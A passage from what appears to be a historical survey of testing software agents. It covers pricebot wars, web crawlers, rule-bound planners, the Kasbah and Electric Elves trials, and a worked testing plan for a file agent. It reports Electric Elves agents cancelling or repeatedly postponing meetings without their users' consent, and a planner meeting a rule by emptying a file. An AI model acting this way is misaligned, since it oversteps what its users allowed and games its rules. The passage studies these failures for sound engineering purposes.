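At 64 cents or more, A undercuts B. At 63, A does better by going back to 100. The same rule applies to B, and the result is a cycle of 38 days:

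| Day | Change | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A raises its price | 100 | 63 | $10.00 | $10.40 |
| 2 | B undercuts | 100 | 99 | $10.00 | $39.20 |
| 3 | A undercuts | 98 | 99 | $38.40 | $9.80 |
| 38 | B undercuts | 64 | 63 | $2.80 | $10.40 |
| 39 | A raises its price | 100 | 63 | $10.00 | $10.40 |

Between days 3 and 38, the price falls by one cent a day. Over the cycle, A earns an average of $15.21 a day and B earns $15.71. If both had kept their prices at 100, each would have earned $25.

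A tester who checked one of these agents alone would find nothing wrong. The formula is a perfect oracle, and the other seller can charge only 51 whole-cent prices from 50 to 100, so the tester could try them all and see the agent choose the most profitable reply every time. Complete coverage of the agent's inputs would not reveal that two copies of it lose almost 40% of the profit they could have made.

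The size of the price war depends on how many buyers compare prices:

| Buyers who compare prices | Lowest price in the cycle |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 84 cents |
| 40% | 72 cents |
| 60% | 63 cents |
| 80% | 56 cents |

Adding sellers does not stop the cycle of falling and rebounding prices. Greenwald and Kephart simulated five sellers with a cost of 0.5 and a maximum price of 1, in a market where three-quarters of the buyers looked for the cheapest offer. Prices repeatedly fell to about 0.53 and then jumped back to 1.

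They also simulated a simpler pricebot that ignores the other sellers. It keeps moving its price in the same direction while its profit rises, and reverses when its profit falls. When all sellers used this method, prices stayed high and they earned more than the apparently smarter agents did. But a single undercutting agent could take most of the buyers. In the two-seller example, a seller who undercuts a price of 100 earns $39.20 that day instead of $25. A developer who tested the two types separately against fixed prices would prefer the undercutting agent, even though a market full of them is worse for every seller.

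*Price dynamics and quality in information markets* examined five pricing strategies, which ranged from requiring perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power to requiring very little of either. Most of the strategies led to large cyclical price wars when buyers cared mainly about price, but all five settled at the prices game theory predicted when buyers cared mainly about quality.

The explanation given there is the shape of the "profit landscape", which shows how a seller's profit depends on the prices in the market. In the two-seller example, A's profit has one peak just below B's price and another at 100 cents. As B's price falls, the first peak shrinks until the one at 100 cents is higher, and A then raises its price to 100 cents. If a small price difference moved only a few buyers, A's profit would not change so abruptly at B's price, and the sellers' prices could stabilize.

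Whether a price war is a fault depends on who is judging. Buyers in the two-seller example pay about 81 cents on average instead of 100, so most of them would probably welcome it. They would have more reason to complain about the simpler agents, which keep prices high even though nobody told them to collude. A tester needs to decide what the market as a whole should do, as well as what each agent should do.

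Testing agents in groups also increases the number of cases to test. If five sellers each use one of five strategies, 126 mixtures are possible, and the developer of one agent usually doesn't know which strategies the others will use. The developer can easily simulate all 126, but a competitor may release an agent that uses a sixth strategy.

### Faults outside the simulator's assumptions

A simulated market contains only what its designers put in it. In the example, neither seller has an owner who checks the accounts after a week and switches the agent off, and no buyer notices the pattern and waits for the price to reach 63 cents. A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions about buyers and sellers, but researchers have to watch real people to find out whether those assumptions are true.

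Testers can check how much a result depends on an assumption by varying it, but only if they are aware of the assumption. For example, the price war still occurs if A and B change their prices on the same day instead of taking turns. Both prices start at 100, fall together to 63 and then jump back, and each agent earns about $15.75 a day.

More runs do not reveal failures caused by conditions the simulator leaves out, such as ice on an aircraft's wings. A genetic algorithm would not find these failures either, because it can only combine the faults and weather that someone has programmed.

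Errors in the simulator can also distort an automated search. A simulator's equations may be accurate for normal flight but wrong when the aircraft is tilted steeply. If the wrong equations cause simulated crashes, scenarios with steep tilts get high scores, and the algorithm produces more of them. The developers may then spend weeks fixing a controller that would have coped in a real aircraft. Engineers can repeat some of the worst scenarios on better equipment to identify these false alarms. The opposite error is harder to notice, because if the simulated aircraft recovers from a tilt that would make a real one crash, the scenario gets a low score and the algorithm drops it.

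## Internet agents: built-in safeguards and trials with users

Developers could test an internet agent on the real internet at almost no cost, so they did not have to build a simulated one. But internet users had not agreed to take part in a test, and a faulty agent could harm them. Some developers therefore built safeguards into their agents, and others tested theirs with volunteers.

### Crawlers on other people's servers

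A web crawler, often called a robot in the 1990s, retrieves a page, then the pages it links to, and so on. Each page comes from a server that somebody else runs and pays for. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) told programmers how to avoid upsetting the people who run these servers. He knew the problems because robots regularly visited his own server.

A robot can request hundreds of pages a minute, which puts a heavy load on a server. Koster asked robot authors to limit their robots to one request a minute, or preferably one every five minutes. At one a minute, copying a site with 10,000 pages takes about a week. A robot can work faster by rotating between servers. If it visits 100 servers in turn, it can retrieve 100 pages a minute while each server receives only one request a minute.

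Slow robots can still do harm. GNU's *Introduction to RES* mentions robots that retrieved the same files repeatedly, and others that ran scripts with side effects, such as voting. Unlike a person, a simple robot can't tell that a link casts a vote, so it follows the link like any other.

Koster wanted robot authors to find faults on their own machines first, by setting up several local servers and testing repeatedly on them. When the robot first visited outside servers, it should start from a page that links to nearby ones. After a small run, the author should study the results and estimate what would happen with thousands of pages.

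Local pages are likely to be tidier than the rest of the web. The guidelines warn about links with a missing quotation mark and about machines with several names, whose pages a robot may copy once under each name. A robot's author can reproduce both problems on a local server, but only after learning about them.

Much of the other advice concerns control after release. The robot should send its name and its author's e-mail address with every request, and keep a log of where it has been. The author should be able to suspend it, cancel it or make it skip a server, and should not leave it running while away for the weekend. These measures limit the damage from faults that the tests missed, as the disabling command did for the Remote Agent. With robots, though, strangers often had to notice the fault and complain. Koster describes one robot that retrieved the same 100 or so documents three times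 in four days. The machine it ran on gave no way to find out who was running it.

Server owners could also use a file called robots.txt to list paths that robots should not visit. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* warns that nobody enforces these limits, and Ariadne's *Showing Robots the Door* says that the designer or user of a robot decides whether to respect them. The file also can't protect a voting script that the owner forgot to list.

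### Rules that a planner must not break

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed giving planning agents a list of forbidden effects. The title refers to Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, even if someone orders it to. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

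They named their main type of rule *dont-disturb*. It contains a statement $C$ that the agent must not make false. To protect files without a backup, $C$ can be

$$\mathrm{OnTape}(f) \vee \mathrm{File}(f)$$

In words, $f$ is on tape or still exists as a file. Let $W_0$ describe the world when the agent receives its order, and $W_j$ the world after the $j$-th action of its plan. The plan obeys the rule if, for every $f$ and every $j$,

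$$\text{if } W_0 \models C(f), \text{ then } W_j \models C(f)$$

where $\models$ means that the description on the left implies the statement on the right. The rule forbids only new violations. If someone else has already deleted a file without a backup, the agent doesn't have to bring it back. Rules of this type can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all.

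Each time the planner considers adding an action to its plan, it compares the action's effects with the rules. Deleting a file called paper.tex makes $\mathrm{File}(\mathrm{paper.tex})$ false, which breaks the rule unless the file is on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

| Response | When it is possible | For deleting paper.tex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disavow | The harmful effect was already true at the start | No, because the file exists |
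| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false first | No, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | The planner can satisfy the rule in another way | Yes, by copying the file to tape first |
| Refuse | Always | The planner must look for another way to free space |

Suppose 93 of the disk's 100 megabytes are in use and the agent may delete only two files: an old 2.5-megabyte mail file that is already on tape, and paper.tex, a 2-megabyte file that has not been copied there. Deleting the mail file leaves 90.5 megabytes in use, which is still too many, so the agent copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it too, leaving 88.5. If the tape drive is broken, no safe plan exists and the agent must refuse the order.

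The Remote Agent's testers also checked plans against rules, but on the ground and with test cases they had chosen. An agent that checks every plan during planning is also protected when a user gives it an order no tester anticipated. The check is fast because the work for each new action grows only with the number of its effects and the length of the rules.

But the planner prevents only the harms that somebody has listed, and only as they were described. If the tape holds last month's version of paper.tex, $\mathrm{OnTape}(\mathrm{paper.tex})$ may count as true, and the agent can delete the only copy of the current version. It could also free the space by emptying the file instead of deleting it, which satisfies the rule. Someone who noticed these gaps could write a better rule about contents and versions, but testing the planner would not reveal the gaps, because the planner is working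 correctly.

The rules also provide no way to weigh one harm against another. The agent would let the disk fill up rather than delete a worthless file that had no backup. Weld and Etzioni considered assigning a value to every state of the world, which would allow such comparisons, but the agent might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one.

A weaker type of rule, *restore*, requires only that a condition be true again when the agent has finished. For example, an agent may uncompress a file to print it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. Orders take priority over these rules, so the agent may leave a mess if it has no other way to do what the user wants. It may also leave one unnecessarily, because the planner finds a way to reach the goal before it plans the cleaning up, and may choose a method whose effects it can't undo. Weld and Etzioni report that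 this did not happen in the cases they investigated, probably because most actions on a computer are easy to reverse.

They assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable effect, none of which is true on a network. Another user might erase the tape just before the agent deletes paper.tex, and the agent would then destroy the last copy even though its plan had passed every check. They said these were the most important assumptions to weaken. Gordon, who answered their call for safe agents with work on learning agents, similarly assumed that the agents could observe each other perfectly.

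### A six-hour market at MIT

Kasbah's agents had a much simpler safeguard, the price limit set by the owner. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a trial on 30 October 1996 in which the 171 attendees of a symposium (about 200, according to the abstract) could use these agents. None had heard of Kasbah before, and many were not technically minded.

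Each person received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. From 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., they could create agents to buy and sell nine kinds of object, such as mugs, watches and boxes of chocolates. They shared 20 computers, and a pager alerted them when an agent made a deal. To give the money some value, anyone with enough bits could buy wine at the end of the day for 70 bits a bottle.

The agents were simpler than those in the original Kasbah. In early tests, people had seemed uncomfortable delegating a purchase to a program whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' trust might limit the sophistication of such agents more than the state of artificial intelligence did. The new agents improved on the old ones in that they requested the best current offer from the marketplace when looking for a deal. But if another agent approached first with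 an acceptable price, they still took it without looking for a better one.

The participants created 625 agents, and 510 of these made deals, for a total of 255 sales between pairs of agents. The 82% success rate overstates how well the agents did, because the organisers added their own agents shortly before the close to distribute the remaining goods. Owners changed or deleted their agents 6.5 times each on average, or about 1,100 times in all. The trial is therefore good evidence that people could control these agents, but little evidence of how the agents would have done if left alone.

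Owners could choose between three strategies. An "anxious" buying agent raised its offer steadily, a "frugal" one waited until late in the day, and a "cool-headed" one was in between. Chavez and colleagues expected anxious agents to make deals more often. This was true for mugs, where 90% of the anxious buyers and 65% of the frugal ones succeeded, but frugal agents did best for most other goods. Chavez and colleagues suggest that owners may have changed the prices by hand. Another possible reason is that all three strategies reached the owner's limit by 5 p.m., so the choice should have affected the time and price of a deal more than whether it happened.

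Prices differed as expected. Anxious agents paid about 45 on average for a mug, and frugal ones about 25. But the owners chose the strategies themselves, and someone who badly wanted a mug might have both picked the anxious strategy and set a higher limit. The organisers would have had to assign the strategies at random to separate the two effects. They also did not properly record how long each agent took to make a deal, which would have been a better measure of the difference between the strategies.

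In the trial, some people's agents bought more than their owners could pay for, a problem that tests of single agents could not have found. If someone with 50 bits created three buying agents with a limit of 30 each, the agents could together spend 90 without any of them exceeding its limit. Some owners had misunderstood their agents' tactics, some had expected to sell things sooner, and others had assumed they would get credit. Chavez and colleagues had considered letting an owner link several agents, so that the others would stop once one had made a deal, but they thought it would take too long to explain. They also suggest a shared spending limit, which would have solved the problem in this example but required more communication and cooperation between agents than the system allowed.

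Another surprise was a rumour that everyone would receive a free watch at the end of the day. People hurried to change their watch-buying agents, and the price of watches fell sharply until they learned that the rumour was false. A simulated market like those described earlier would contain such a rumour only if a researcher had thought to program one.

Some conditions were less realistic. If one party to a deal did not turn up, the organisers completed it with their own goods and money, so nobody suffered from an unreliable trading partner. Towards the end of the day, anyone with fewer than 70 bits had no reason to save them, and prices rose. Both effects came from the trial's design and might not occur in a market with real money.

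The organisers hoped that agents would make trading between individuals cheaper and easier, but they had no comparison group that traded another way, such as through a noticeboard. Even if they had put half of the participants in such a group, only a large difference would have been convincing. With about 85 people in each group and a success rate of around 80%, the standard error of the difference would have been about six percentage points. The true uncertainty would have been greater, because people in the same market do not behave independently. The rumour about the watches, for example, reached many buyers at once.

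In February 1998, a version opened to all of MIT, where people could trade their own books and music for real money. Although 719 people joined, they completed too few deals for the numbers to be conclusive. With several hundred agents in the system, two agents could take several minutes to complete a deal. The earlier trial had given everyone goods to sell, money to spend and a deadline, so its busy trading was a poor guide to how much people would trade with their own goods and money and no imposed deadline.

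### Office assistants that acted without an answer

A six-hour trial is unlikely to reveal faults that take weeks to appear or that depend on people's daily routines. *Electric Elves* describes a system that ran day and night at its developers' research institute from 1 June 2000. Its agents rescheduled meetings, chose speakers for research meetings, tracked people's whereabouts and organised lunches. They reached users through computers, fax machines, mobile phones and handheld organisers.

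Each user's agent used examples of the user's decisions to learn when to act by itself and when to ask. In early tests, an agent that asked would wait indefinitely for an answer, which kept the other people in the meeting waiting too. The developers added a time limit, after which the agent acted on its own.

They later described several bad decisions this version made in daily use. One agent cancelled a meeting between its user and the director of his division, because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user did not reply in time. A third agent volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give. One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

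The repeated delays added up to about four hours, yet the agent had applied its learned rule correctly every time. A tester who checked single decisions would have approved each one, since waiting another five minutes for a late colleague is usually reasonable. The rule was at fault because it ignored the growing annoyance of everyone else. The cancelled research meeting was instead caused by the time limit, which the developers had added to fix one problem but which forced the agent to act in the kind of case where it had learned to ask.

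The developers then replaced the fixed limit with a method for planning in advance when the agent should ask, wait or act, based on the likely harm to the user and the team. Someone still has to estimate that harm, for example how much worse it is to miss a meeting with the director than one with a colleague.

These failures are stronger evidence than the favourable comments at the MIT symposium. A single real case proves that a fault exists, but if a fault affects one user in 100, there is an 18% chance that none of 171 users will encounter it. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of decisions the agents made.

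Some users of Electric Elves were its own developers, who could recognise what had gone wrong and were probably more patient than customers would have been. Their use of the system helped uncover faults but gave little evidence of whether ordinary office workers would accept it.

### Finding faults in groups of agents

When many agents run on different computers, it can be difficult to tell which one caused an error. Kasbah's developers avoided much of this problem by running all their agents inside one program, which gave each agent a turn before any agent had another. They chose this design because running the agents concurrently would have caused synchronisation difficulties. The design depended on every agent finishing its turn promptly, which the developers could ensure only because they had written all the agents themselves.

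Wooldridge and Jennings point out in *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development* that almost every system with several agents begins on a single computer, where the developer can record everything in one place. They call it a "very dangerous fallacy" to assume that the results will carry over to a real network. On a network, the agents may start at different times or wait for each other forever, and no single record shows what they are all doing.

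Systems with more agents are also harder to test. Ten agents form 45 pairs that may exchange messages, and 20 agents form 190. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest that the behaviour of more than about ten agents can become too complex to manage, and that often the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it repeatedly. They recommend restricting which agents can communicate and keeping exchanges as simple as a request and a reply, so that testers have less to examine and fewer things can go wrong.

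*Visualization and Debugging of Distributed Multiagent Systems* (Ndumu, Nwana and colleagues, 1999) describes tools that recover some of the lost overview of the system. Each tool queries the agents on the network, combines their answers and displays one aspect of the system. The developers tried the tools on four applications, in travel, telephone networks, business processes and electronic commerce.

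A related patent by Nwana, Lee and Ndumu (1999) for British Telecommunications explains why it helps to combine several partial views, such as the messages between agents and the progress of jobs inside one agent. Suppose a travel agent program asks a hotel agent for a room and gets no reply. The message record shows only that the reply is missing. If the request is not in the hotel agent's job list, it was probably lost on the way. If the job is still waiting, the hotel agent may need something from a third agent. If the job is finished, the reply may have been lost.

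Such tools help a developer explain a failure after noticing it. They do not determine whether the agents' behaviour is acceptable, so the developer still needs an oracle. Querying the agents also uses some of their processing time, which may change the order of events and hide a fault like the Remote Agent's deadlock.

### How ordinary developers tested their agents

Nobody seems to have surveyed how agent developers of the 1990s tested their programs. The closest substitute is the judgement of Wooldridge and Jennings, who had a decade of experience with such systems, from industrial control to searching the internet. They write that developers treated each project as an experiment and forgot that they were also producing software. By their account, project plans covered agent designs and methods of cooperation but neglected specification, verification and testing, and projects failed as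 a result.

Wooldridge and Jennings also saw developers mistake prototypes for finished systems. It is easy to build a few agents that do something fairly useful, but much harder to make them reliable, because they run concurrently, have complicated interfaces and behave differently in different contexts. Some managers started a project without deciding what the agents were for, and so had no way to tell whether it was succeeding. Since there were no methods designed for agents, Wooldridge and Jennings recommended using existing methods for object-oriented software. They also advised starting with as little artificial intelligence as possible and adding more once the simple version worked.

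They admit that their evidence seems anecdotal, and they do not say how many projects made each mistake. The mistakes are plausible, but two experienced researchers may remember failed projects better than uneventful ones. Published descriptions of agents don't show how common the mistakes were either. A paper that does not mention testing may describe an untested agent, or one that was tested carefully but whose design took up the limited space.

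## What a testing regime would need to cover

Agent developers of the late 1990s complained about different things. Smith and colleagues lacked a measure of coverage, the participants in NASA's workshop of December 2000 lacked clear requirements, and Wooldridge and Jennings saw projects that neglected testing. These complaints, together with the faults that agents showed in tests and in use, suggest ten things that an adequate testing regime would need:

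| What the regime needs | A failure it addresses | Method available around 2000 | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit requirements | Kasbah's agents followed their rule and passed up better offers | Rules in logic, with a translation for engineers to review | The rules may be incomplete |
| A measure of coverage | The planner's tests left out turns longer than 20 minutes | All-pairs cases | No measure for a planner's domain model |
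| An independent oracle | A planner can obey a model that is itself wrong | A second set of rules and an automatic checker | The checker can't tell a poor plan from a good one |
| Off-nominal and adversarial cases | Winikoff's robot kept trying to pick up rubbish that wasn't there | Simulated faults and genetic algorithms | The simulator contains only the faults that somebody programmed |
| Tests of timing and concurrency | The Remote Agent's executive deadlocked in flight | Model checking | Engineers had to build most of the models by hand |
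| Tests with other agents | Pricebots drove each other's profits down | Simulated markets | A competitor's agent may use an unknown strategy |
| Retesting after each change or learning step | A time limit added to Electric Elves led an agent to cancel a research meeting | Regression tests, and Gordon's reverification for small plans | No good method for neural networks that learn in use |
| A tested way to stop the agent | The blocked executive left the ion engine running | A disabling command and separate fault protection | Stopping at the wrong moment can do harm |
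| Monitoring in use | An office agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times | Logs and messages to operators | Someone has to recognise the problem |
| A rule for when the evidence is enough | Deep Space 1's managers had no objective measure of the planner's reliability | Review boards and the $3/n$ bound | The bound needs a realistic sample of use |

Testers need explicit requirements before they can write an oracle or decide what counts as a failure. Pecheur and colleagues report the view that nobody can verify a system without a formal specification of its requirements. They add that NASA's developers rarely wrote one for autonomous and adaptive systems.

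Requirements should also describe the real world rather than the software, as Winikoff recommends, following the software researcher Daniel Jackson. For a radiation machine, that means the dose the patient receives, not the dose the program calculates. The goal of Winikoff's rubbish robot, by contrast, was a map with no rubbish left on it. If the map wrongly showed a dirty spot as clean, the robot never went there, and it achieved its goal with rubbish still on the grid.

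A measure of coverage would help with more than choosing test cases. Smith and colleagues point out that testers who know where the gaps are, but have no time to fill them, can at least tell the project manager which inputs to avoid. After a change to the domain model, testers could rerun only the cases that exercise the changed parts. Managers could find out how much retesting a proposed change would need before approving it.

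Monitoring doesn't have to use much bandwidth. According to the *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report*, the Remote Agent sent an average of 10 bits per second to the ground, or about 130 kilobytes over its 29-hour first run. The messages covered the start of each task, the diagnosis of each device and the planner's progress. But Nayak and colleagues write that the team watched the experiment around the clock. A company with 100,000 users can't have people do that for each user, so programs would have to read most of the messages.

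An agent can also check whether it is still in a situation it was built for. Livingstone's models included power switches that the Remote Agent never operated. If the power system entered a state outside the scope of the experiment, Livingstone could send a request to abort the experiment. This precaution is sensible, but it works only for states that the engineers put in the models.

### Advice from the December 2000 workshop

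The workshop's organisers invited 28 specialists in verification and validation and 14 developers of autonomous and adaptive systems. They wanted the developers to learn which methods they could use, and the specialists to see how complex NASA's systems were.

The participants advised combining several methods, because a single method rarely gives good results on a real problem. Winikoff later showed how two methods can check each other. He reduced his robot's world to a grid of four locations, with at most three units of rubbish in each. His program ran the robot from every combination of true and mapped amounts of rubbish, carrying capacity, load, number of bins and starting position. The 35,840,000 runs took just under 44 minutes and revealed four kinds of error.

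He then tried random starting positions and maps. A hundred random tests found only two of the four errors, but a thousand found all four in less than half a second. Without the exhaustive runs, he could not have known that a hundred tests were too few.

This comparison assumes that most faults show up in small cases, and Winikoff cites experiments on various models that support this. One exception is a fault in the binary search program in Sun's Java library. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part that remains. To find the middle, the program added the positions of the two ends and divided by two. Programmers had proved this method correct, but the sum could exceed the largest number that a 32-bit integer can hold. This happens only in lists of more than about a billion items, so exhaustive tests of short lists would not reveal it.

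Another recommendation was to design systems to be easy to verify. For example, a fault-diagnosis program is much easier to check if the equipment it monitors can simulate faults. Smith and colleagues, who had lost much of their time to changing interfaces, also recommended that engineers agree on stable interfaces for testing during design.

The participants also suggested checking an agent's decisions while it runs. A planner can take shortcuts in its search, and a model checker or similar program can then verify the plan before the executive carries it out. The Remote Agent could have stayed idle if the check failed. But the testers' ground checker took about two minutes per plan. If it ran on a workstation 35 times as fast as the spacecraft's computer, the same check on board could have taken more than an hour.

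The workshop report separates finding errors from certifying that a system is correct. Developers look for errors throughout the project, while certification is more often done by independent people who examine the finished product. Certification therefore needs new test cases that resemble normal use, in addition to the awkward ones developers use to find errors.

### Testing an agent that manages files

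Suppose a company wants to apply these ideas to a file-management agent before releasing it. The agent moves files into folders, copies old ones to an archive and deletes the originals when the disk is nearly full. It plans from a fixed model of the available commands, but learns from the user's corrections which kinds of file to keep at hand. This learning changes only a score for each kind of file. If the score is high enough, the agent archives such files without asking.

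Gordon gives "Never delete a user's file" as an example of a property that an agent could check. This agent needs a different rule because it has to delete files to free space, and it could obey Gordon's rule and still destroy a file's contents by emptying it. The developers could instead require that the user be able to recover every saved version of a file for 30 days. They could also require the agent to change only the folders it has been given, and to stop within one second of being told to, leaving every file intact.

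An agent that does nothing would satisfy all of these rules, so the developers also require it to free the requested space whenever it can do so without breaking them.

To make the agent easier to verify, they put a small program, the guard, between the agent and the disk. The guard refuses to empty or delete a file unless the archive holds its current version. The agent can't reach the disk in any other way, and learning can't change the guard. The company then tests the system in this order:

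| Stage | Tests | What blocks release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard | Every short series of commands on very small disks, and every order of concurrent steps | Any lost version |
| Stopping | A stop command after each step of each operation | A damaged file or a late stop |
| Planner | All-pairs cases and deliberately awkward ones, with an automatic checker | A broken rule, or too many failures to free space when a safe plan exists |
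| Learning | Corrections from careful, careless and inconsistent users | A broken rule, or forgotten preferences |
| Other programs | A second file agent, a backup program and other users | A lost version or an endless exchange |
| Volunteers | Suggestions at first, then independent action | A serious mistake, or more minor ones than the company agreed to accept |

The guard comes first because it protects the user from faults in everything else. To test it exhaustively, the developers could use a disk with three files. The archive may hold the current version of a file, an old version or none, and another program may or may not have the file open. This gives six possibilities per file, or 216 for three files. The disk may also be full or not, and the archive may be working or not, which brings the total to 864 starting situations.

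In each situation, the agent can move, archive, empty or delete any of the three files, so it has 12 possible commands. This gives 1,728 sequences of three commands, and about 1.5 million combinations of sequence and starting situation. At the speed of Winikoff's robot runs, testing them all would take about two minutes.

These tests could still miss a fault that depends on timing. Suppose the agent archives a file, the guard checks that the archive holds the current version, and the agent then deletes the file. The user may save a new version at any point:

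| When the user saves | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Before the agent copies the file | The archive receives the new version |
| After the copy but before the check | The guard refuses the deletion |
| After the check but before the deletion | The new version is lost |
| After the deletion | The user's program creates the file again |

The interval between the check and the deletion may last only a few microseconds, but a model checker would try the case where another program saves the file during it. Failing to allow for that case is the same kind of mistake as the missed signal in the Remote Agent's executive, and the solution is similar. The guard must prevent other programs from saving the file during that interval.

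If the guard is correct, the agent can't lose a saved version whatever scores it learns, so nobody has to repeat these tests after each learning step. But the agent could still learn to archive files the user needs every day. To catch this, the developers could have it keep a list of decisions the user has confirmed. After each update, a program would check the new scores against this list and restore the old scores if too many of those decisions had changed.

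The tests with other programs might include a case where two users share a folder. One user's agent has learned to move finished reports to the archive, and the other's has learned to keep them in the folder. The agents could then move the same report back and forth all day, even though each is following its user's preferences. A limit on how often an agent may move the same file without asking would stop this.

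The volunteers' agents should start with limited independence. The *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* distinguishes six levels of autonomy, from commands that bypass the agent to goals for which it makes its own plans. The Remote Agent's team had intended to begin with a plan made on the ground and give the agent more freedom later. Similarly, the file agent could spend its first weeks only suggesting changes, which would show how often users disagree with it before its mistakes have any effect.

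Suppose 60 volunteers then let the agent act on its own, and it makes 50 decisions for each of them without a serious mistake. If the 3,000 decisions were independent, the $3/n$ rule would give an upper bound of one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions. But the agent may repeatedly make mistakes for someone who organises files in an unusual way, so it is safer to count people. For 60 volunteers, the upper bound is 5% of users, or 5,000 people if the company has 100,000 customers.

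Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a serious mistake. With a reliable guard, the user may need ten minutes to recover a file from the archive. Without one, the user may lose the file permanently, and a trial with 60 people would be much too small. The company should set these limits before the trial, when nobody has a reason to adjust them to fit the results.

After release, the company can count how often users reverse the agent's actions. If the number rises suddenly, the company can switch all the agents back to only making suggestions. A new version of the planner would have to repeat the planner tests and all later stages, and a change to the guard would require repeating every stage.

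### Proof or finding errors

At the December 2000 workshop, one session was supposed to cover systems with many interacting components, including groups of agents. The participants instead argued about whether verification was worthwhile. Only two of the 16 participants were NASA researchers who worked on autonomy and adaptation, and one participant said the others spent the whole time justifying formal methods to those two.

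Some participants wanted developers to prove a design correct before implementing it. They accepted that such proofs are hard, but thought them worth the effort for the critical parts of a system. After the workshop, many participants seemed worried that people were avoiding proofs in favour of automated ways of finding errors, such as model checking.

Pecheur explains why model checking was easier to adopt. A theorem prover, a program that helps construct a mathematical proof, can in principle handle a system of any size, but a highly skilled user has to guide it. A model checker searches automatically, and Pecheur hoped it would eventually be "just another button" in a programmer's usual tools. But a model checker can search only systems of limited size.

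Winikoff also argues for proof on the grounds that proofs are easier to combine than test results. Suppose testers have checked separately that the file agent can archive a file and that it can delete one. These tests don't show that it can do one after the other, because archiving may leave the disk in a state that the deletion tests did not include. But if one proof shows that archiving always leaves a current copy, and another shows that deletion is safe whenever a current copy exists, then archiving followed by deletion is safe. The timing problem would violate the condition of the second proof, so the developers would have to rule it out first.

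This advantage is greatest when engineers start from the components. Participants at the workshop noted that it is often very hard to divide a requirement for a whole system into requirements for its parts. For example, it is not obvious what each pricebot would have to do to prevent a price war in the market.

Accidents provide the strongest evidence against relying mainly on proofs of programs. Winikoff cites an analysis by Donald MacKenzie of about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. More than 90% resulted from faulty interaction between people and computers, often because of poor interfaces or organisational failings. Physical faults such as electromagnetic interference were involved in 4%, and software bugs in at most 3%. A proof that a program meets its specification would have prevented few of these deaths unless the specification had included the people who used the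 program.

These percentages don't show that bugs are harmless. Of the 30 deaths attributed to software, 28 came from a single failure of a Patriot missile system, so one more such accident would have almost doubled the share. Also, few agents in 1992 acted without a person checking their decisions. As people hand over more decisions to software, software faults may cause more accidents and human error fewer.

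The disagreement is easier to resolve for a particular component than in general. The file agent's guard is a good candidate for proof because it is small, has a precise rule and protects the user from serious harm. Proof is of little use for the learned scores, which have no precise specification because only the user knows which files he or she wants at hand. The workshop likewise advised using formal methods only on critical parts, especially those the developers trust least.

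### How much testing is worth its cost

On the Remote Agent project, model checking took the Ames group about 13 weeks of work and found five errors, or 2.6 weeks per error. Testing the planner took roughly 34 weeks over six releases, and the selected cases found 129 bugs, or about a quarter of a week per bug. By this measure, testing was about ten times as efficient.

But the measure treats all bugs as equally important, and the deadlock in flight showed how easily tests can miss the kind of bug that model checking found. Building the model also took most of the 13 weeks, and better tools would reduce that work.

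Pecheur argues that early verification saves money because the cost of repairing a fault grows exponentially during development. He cites two expensive failures, the division fault in early Pentium processors and the destruction of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Silicon Graphics used related methods and produced chips that worked the first time they were made. However, Pecheur chose these cases to support his argument, and he says himself that software is much harder to verify than hardware.

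A manager could in principle compare the time a check takes with the time it would be expected to save. Suppose a failure caused by a timing fault would set a project back 200 weeks, and 13 weeks of model checking would reveal the fault. The check is worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is above 6.5%. At 10%, the expected loss is 20 weeks, and at 2% it is four. Two managers who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite decisions because they estimate this chance differently.

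The workshop participants wanted quantitative measures of the costs and benefits of each method. Most of NASA's latest funding programmes already required projects to mention such measures, but the workshop report gives no results. To obtain such results, an organisation would have to apply several methods to the same agent, record the hours spent on each and classify the faults found by likely harm.

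Winikoff recommends matching the amount of evidence to the risk, again following Jackson, who writes that "dependability is a trade-off between benefits and risks". One way to organise the evidence is a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out each claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions it depends on.

For the file agent, the main claim is that users can recover their files. This assumes that the guard is correct, that every command goes through it and that the archive works. The developers can support the first assumption with the exhaustive tests and model checking, and the second by inspecting the agent's permissions. The archive could fail at any time after release, so a program should regularly restore a few files from it and stop all deletions if a restore fails. Winikoff mentions a proposal of this kind by John Rushby,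 in which monitors check a system's assumptions while it runs.

A safety case can still leave out an assumption. If the archive is on the same disk as the original files, the guard may work perfectly and every test restoration may succeed, but a single disk failure will destroy both copies. Writing the argument down lets someone else look for such gaps. A release rule could then require that the agent pass its tests and that an independent reviewer accept each step of the argument.

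### Agents based on language models

Most of the ten items apply in much the same way to newer agents based on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. Developers turn these models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The user of such an agent that managed files would still need a guard that checks each command, a way to stop the agent, and a working archive.

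Test coverage is harder to measure for a language model than it was for the Remote Agent's planner, because the model has no list of constraints that testers can count. Its instructions are in ordinary language, so two requests with almost the same meaning may lead to different actions. Developers also often let the model choose its words partly at random, so two runs of the same test can differ even if no other program is running. Testers therefore have to repeat each case to find out how often it fails.

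Many of these models stop learning before release, which puts them in the easier of the workshop's two groups. But an agent may store notes about its user and read them later, so its behaviour can change in use even though the network stays the same. Testing the network alone is therefore not enough. A developer may also replace the network with a newer one, which is a much larger change than any single learning step in Gordon's experiments.

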